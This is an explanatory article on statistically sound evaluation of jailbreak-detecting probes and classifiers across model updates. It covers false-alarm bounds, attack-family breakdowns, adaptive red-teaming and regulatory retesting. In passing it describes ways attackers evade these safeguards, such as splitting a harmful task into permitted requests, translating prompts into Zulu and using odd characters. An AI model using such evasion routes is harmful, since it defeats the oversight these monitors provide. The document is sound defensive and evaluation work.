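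The third constraint is a realistic share of harmful prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a test with 500 harmful prompts would need 499,500 harmless ones to match. Fortunately, TPR depends only on the harmful prompts and FPR only on the harmless ones, so a tester can measure them on sets of any size and combine them afterwards. With π for the share of harmful prompts in actual use, the share of alarms that are correct is

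precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

A detector with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 38% if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, and 6% if one in ten thousand were. Operators rarely know the true share of harmful prompts, so they should calculate the precision for several possible shares.

This calculation doesn't help if the harmless prompts are unlike real traffic. There should also be a separate set of harmless prompts for each important group of users. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and several text classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. An operator whose users are mostly biologists would not have seen this difference in an overall false positive rate.

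### Four kinds of unfamiliar model

The four held-out tests correspond to the changes an operator is most likely to make:

| Test | Models used in development | Model used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version | Earlier versions from one developer | The latest version |
| Unseen family | Models from several developers | A model from another developer |
| Larger size | The smaller models of a family | The largest one the operator might adopt |
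| Unseen fine-tune | A model and some of its fine-tunes | A fine-tune on a different kind of data |

The last test needs a different kind of data because the damage depends on the kind of data used. In Duan's benchmark, training the models to refuse damaged the harmful-prompt probes most. A tester who tried only instruction-following adapters would have missed this worst case.

If a frozen probe can't run on the test model, the engineer should instead fix the procedure for building the probe. The engineer should write down the choices, including how to pick the layer, before touching the test model, then follow them unchanged. A text guard can run unchanged in all four tests, but if it reads answers, the engineer has to generate new ones with each model.

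The prompts should stay the same at first. If the tester changes the model and the attacks together, a drop in TPR could come from either. Running old and new attacks on both the old and the new model separates the two causes. Take two invented detectors with these TPRs:

| Detector | Old model, old attacks | New model, old attacks | Old model, new attacks | New model, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
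| A | 80% | 78% | 45% | 43% |
| B | 80% | 38% | 77% | 36% |

Detector A needs examples of the new attacks, while detector B needs work after every model update even if attackers do nothing new. A test with only the first and last columns would show a similar drop in performance for both.

The tester should also record which attacks get a harmful answer from the new model and report the true positive rate for those separately, since Luo and colleagues' detector missed most of the jailbreaks that worked.

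### What three versions of the detector reveal

The tester runs three versions of the detector on each test model: one frozen, one recalibrated on fresh harmless prompts, and one retrained on the old labelled prompts. A version passes only if it meets the targets for both false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR). Otherwise, a frozen detector can seem to improve when it is only flagging more prompts of every kind, as Shire and Kim's probe did when Mistral-7B changed from its base to its chat version.

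| Frozen | Recalibrated | Retrained | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The update didn't matter for these prompts | Keep the detector |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The scores have shifted | Reset the threshold |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The old weights no longer fit the model | Retrain the detector or map the activations back |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer, method or training prompts no longer suit the task | Investigate further |

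For the last row, the tester can retrain the detector with some of the new attacks included and test it on attacks from other families. If that works, the old training prompts were too narrow. If it doesn't, the tester may need another layer or a different kind of detector.

A probe that passes after retraining may still have learned only the wording of the prompts, so the tester should train a text-only baseline like Tsatsos's on the same prompts and compare it with the probe.

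The baseline can also serve as a control, because its scores for old prompts can't change when the model does. If the probe and the baseline both get worse on a new set of prompts, the prompts are probably the cause. If only the probe gets worse, the model's activations are more likely to be the cause.

### Separate scores for each family and release

An average over attack families can conceal a family that the detector rarely catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four internal detectors on four models, with a 5% false-positive budget. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, the detector caught fewer than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family. Nine pairs still had such a family after excluding SAA, the attack that uses odd characters. In eight of those nine, Zulu translations were among the poorly detected families.

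The result also depends on which examples the detector stores. On Mistral, a different random draw took MTK from catching every SAA prompt to catching none. A tester should therefore repeat the test with many reference sets and report the worst result along with the median. If one reference set in ten leaves a family of prompts uncovered, a test with five sets would miss the problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a test with thirty would miss it 4% of the time.

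Averages over time cause the same trouble. Consider an invented detector that stays frozen through five successive releases of a model, with a threshold that keeps the FPR at 1% on each:

| Release | TPR on this release | Average TPR so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

For AUT, the malware field's summary of performance over time, the four neighbouring pairs average 0.61, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.35, so the result is

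(0.61 + 0.505 + 0.495 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.49.

A buyer who read only this number would expect the detector to catch about half of all attacks, but it catches only 12% on the release customers are using. A drop on the last release lowers AUT less than the same drop on a middle release would, because the first and last results each belong to only one pair and so count half as much as the others. If the fifth TPR had been 0.58 instead of 0.12, AUT would have been 0.55, only 0.06 higher.

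The running average in the last column also understates the collapse. Pendlebury and colleagues prefer separate results for each period because cumulative results can mislead when reported alone. A report on a safety detector should give the latest and worst results first, then AUT as a supplement.

Suppose the tester now retrains the detector for the fifth release using the old prompts, and the TPR rises to 0.59. The detector's weights must have been out of date, because the threshold was already correct for that release. The attacks can't have caused the failure, because retraining on the old prompts was enough to repair the detector.

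### How many prompts and how many models?

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts. If its true FPR is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting the probability to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate (FPR) is at most about 3/n. If the FPR were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one false alarm. A test with 3,000 prompts and no false alarms therefore supports a limit of about 0.1%, while 500 prompts support a limit of only 0.6%, and 150 prompts a limit of 2%.

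A good detector can easily fail this test. With a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, it would still raise at least one false alarm on 3,000 prompts 78% of the time. To support the same 0.1% limit after one false alarm, the test needs about 4,740 prompts, and after two about 6,300. The tester should choose the number in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless. (Setting a threshold that hits 0.1% accurately is harder still, and takes 64,000 prompts by Berlin's rule.)

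All this assumes that the prompts are independent. Three thousand prompts from thirty users may contain little more information than a few hundred that each come from a different user.

TPRs measured on small attack families are very imprecise. One of the twelve families in Tehabsim and colleagues' test has 19 prompts. MTK caught ten of them on Vicuna, which gives a TPR of 53% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 75%. With 500 prompts, the margin would be about four points either way.

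Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on the developer's behalf, can also turn up only a few vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in about 198,000 on the newest. At the older rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two counts alone therefore don't establish that the newest system is much stronger, though it may well be, and other evidence supports this, including that no jailbreak drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

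The number of models is usually the tightest limit. If a detector's average TPR comes from M models with n harmful prompts each, its standard error is roughly

√(σ_M²/M + σ_P²/(M × n)),

where σ_M is how much the true TPR varies between models and σ_P is the variation between prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. A million prompts on four models still leave an error of σ_M/2.

In the invented example, the five TPRs have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If TPRs followed a bell curve across releases, a 95% prediction interval for the sixth would run from below 0 to above 1. That range covers every possible TPR, so the five results don't narrow down the next one, however precisely the tester measured each of them.

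The same calculation as for false alarms applies to updates. If a detector still works after each of five randomly chosen updates, up to 45% of updates could still break it. Shire and Kim found no stale probe after 16 public updates, which lowers the limit to 17%. Even that figure assumes the updates were independent, though several came from the same model family. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 updates without a failure. Duan's 2,520 results have the same problem because they come from only two models and twelve kinds of update.

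### Cost, closed models and constant updates

Testing three versions of the detector on four models produces twelve results, but a tester needs to run each prompt through each model only once, because the saved activations can be reused for all three versions of a probe. At the price of $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), processing 64,000 prompts of 500 tokens would cost only about $256.

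Testing with new attacks and skilled people is far more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on their final system. An operator with a small budget could run the old labelled prompts and some fresh harmless ones after every update, and save the full protocol for new versions. Duan's predictor could help decide which probes to check first.

Closed models are harder to test because only the developer can read their activations. Testing a similar open model instead would risk the surrogate fallacy. Outsiders can test the whole product by sending it harmless traffic and known attacks and counting what it blocks. They also have to check which model answered. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cyber request, most interfaces send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who looks only for refusals may miss the block.

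Test results from before deployment may not stay valid for future models whose weights change as they learn from users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers such models, though leading models did not yet learn this way at scale when the article appeared in January 2026. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, retesting it automatically if it passes that limit, and stating how long each evaluation is valid.

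For a probe, the distance should be the change in its scores rather than in the activations. An operator could keep a few thousand fixed prompts, run them after each batch of learning, and start a full test if the probe's scores on the harmless prompts or on any attack family moved by more than a set amount. The model mustn't learn from these prompts, or it may treat them differently from ordinary ones.

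### Attackers who adapt and models that don't exist yet

A high true positive rate on published attacks, like those Tehabsim and colleagues used, is little evidence that the detector will catch an attacker who can watch its decisions and try again.

A test can include adaptive attackers if it gives each one the same budget. Anthropic uses an automated test called rewind-attacker, in which a language model without safeguards tries to get help with cyber attacks from the protected model. The attacker can make up to 400 calls. It is notified when the safeguards block a request, and can then return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal inside an isolated computer environment, so a program can check whether the attack worked.

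Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from the evaluation, added seven and replaced the model that checks for cheating. It then ran the revised evaluation on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as well, eight times per model. Without those runs, a difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 could have come from the changed tasks. The two models were about equally robust.

Attackers' tools improve along with the models, so the attacking model should also have a version number. Testing the new system against both the old attacker and a new one would show whether a worse result comes from weaker defences or a stronger attacker.

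Tests that score a detector on single requests will miss some attacks. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, testers had split a task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. A detector that judged each of these requests correctly would let them all through, so it could have a high TPR on single requests and still miss the attack.

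Testers can't run a detector on a model that doesn't exist yet, but they can check how well they would have predicted its performance on past releases. They go back to an earlier release, build the detector using only what existed then, predict its TPR on the following release, and compare the prediction with the result. Repeating this for several successive releases also guards against what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck, where a detector looks better than it is because of one convenient split in time. If the predictions were often wrong by 30 percentage points, the operator should expect a similar error on the next release.

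Test results should also have an expiry date, because new models can arrive within months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the gaps between releases were 84 and 69 days. A month-long trial on live traffic, like the one Cunningham and colleagues ran, would take up almost half of the shorter gap. An operator who wants to upgrade on the day of release has to rely on tests the developer ran beforehand.

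### What developers and regulators ask for now

Anthropic's tests for Fable 5.1 cover several steps of the protocol. The model's cyber safeguards again combine a probe with a language-model classifier. Anthropic measured how many harmful cyber requests the system caught and used real traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to measure how much defensive work it blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked far less of this work than Fable 5 had. Traffic from older models is a sensible substitute before a release, though people may use the new model differently.

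Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on the test of harmful requests, so their scores for individual requests can move closer to the threshold without changing the result. Reporting how far the lowest of these scores are above the threshold would give an earlier warning. Anthropic also tested each model with its own safeguards. That is the right way to measure how well the whole product works, but if the next model did worse, the result wouldn't show whether the model or the classifier was responsible. Running the previous detector unchanged on the new model would help show which.

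Reporting results by category can reveal gaps that may not show up in a total. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's safeguards, which are similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, missed some requests to find flaws in compiled programs, a technique the company considers more useful to attackers than to defenders. The same gap would be more serious on the strongest models, which are much more capable at cyber tasks than Sonnet 5.

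Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1. Reusing a text classifier is less risky than reusing a probe, but a classifier that screens answers still needs to be tested on the new model's answers.

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar assumption when they compared an older classifier system on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a newer one on Opus 4. They argue that the change of model had little effect because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. This is plausible for text classifiers, but it wouldn't justify moving a probe between models. For their final system, which includes a probe, they used activations from Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, and had red-teamers attack the system and model together.

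As another good precaution, their test used about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, all by red-teamers whose work had never gone into training, so the classifiers couldn't benefit from having learned a particular person's habits. But the test cut every conversation off at 20,000 tokens, so it couldn't reveal the kind of failure that Kramár and colleagues found in very long prompts. When the team combined two detectors, they chose the weighting that did best on the test data, which tends to overstate performance, although equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

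Anthropic added a new classifier after a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. In the protocol's terms, this is a TPR for one attack family that the developers already knew. It is good evidence that they fixed the vulnerability, but it doesn't help predict how well the classifier will detect the next new technique.

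In the European Union, the main guidance on retesting is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary framework developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter calls for a full risk-management process at major decisions, including the release of a new model with systemic risks and a significant update to an existing one. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says developers must repeat the full assessment before updating the Model Report that records it, and run lighter tests throughout the model's life. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

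For a detector, the difficulty is deciding which updates are significant. Duan's small adapters damaged frozen probes more than the much heavier training in Tsatsos's study did. A developer who judged significance by the amount of training, or by the gain in the model's abilities, could skip the test when it was most needed. A better trigger would be a change in the detector's scores on a fixed set of prompts, which the developer can measure before deciding whether the update is significant.
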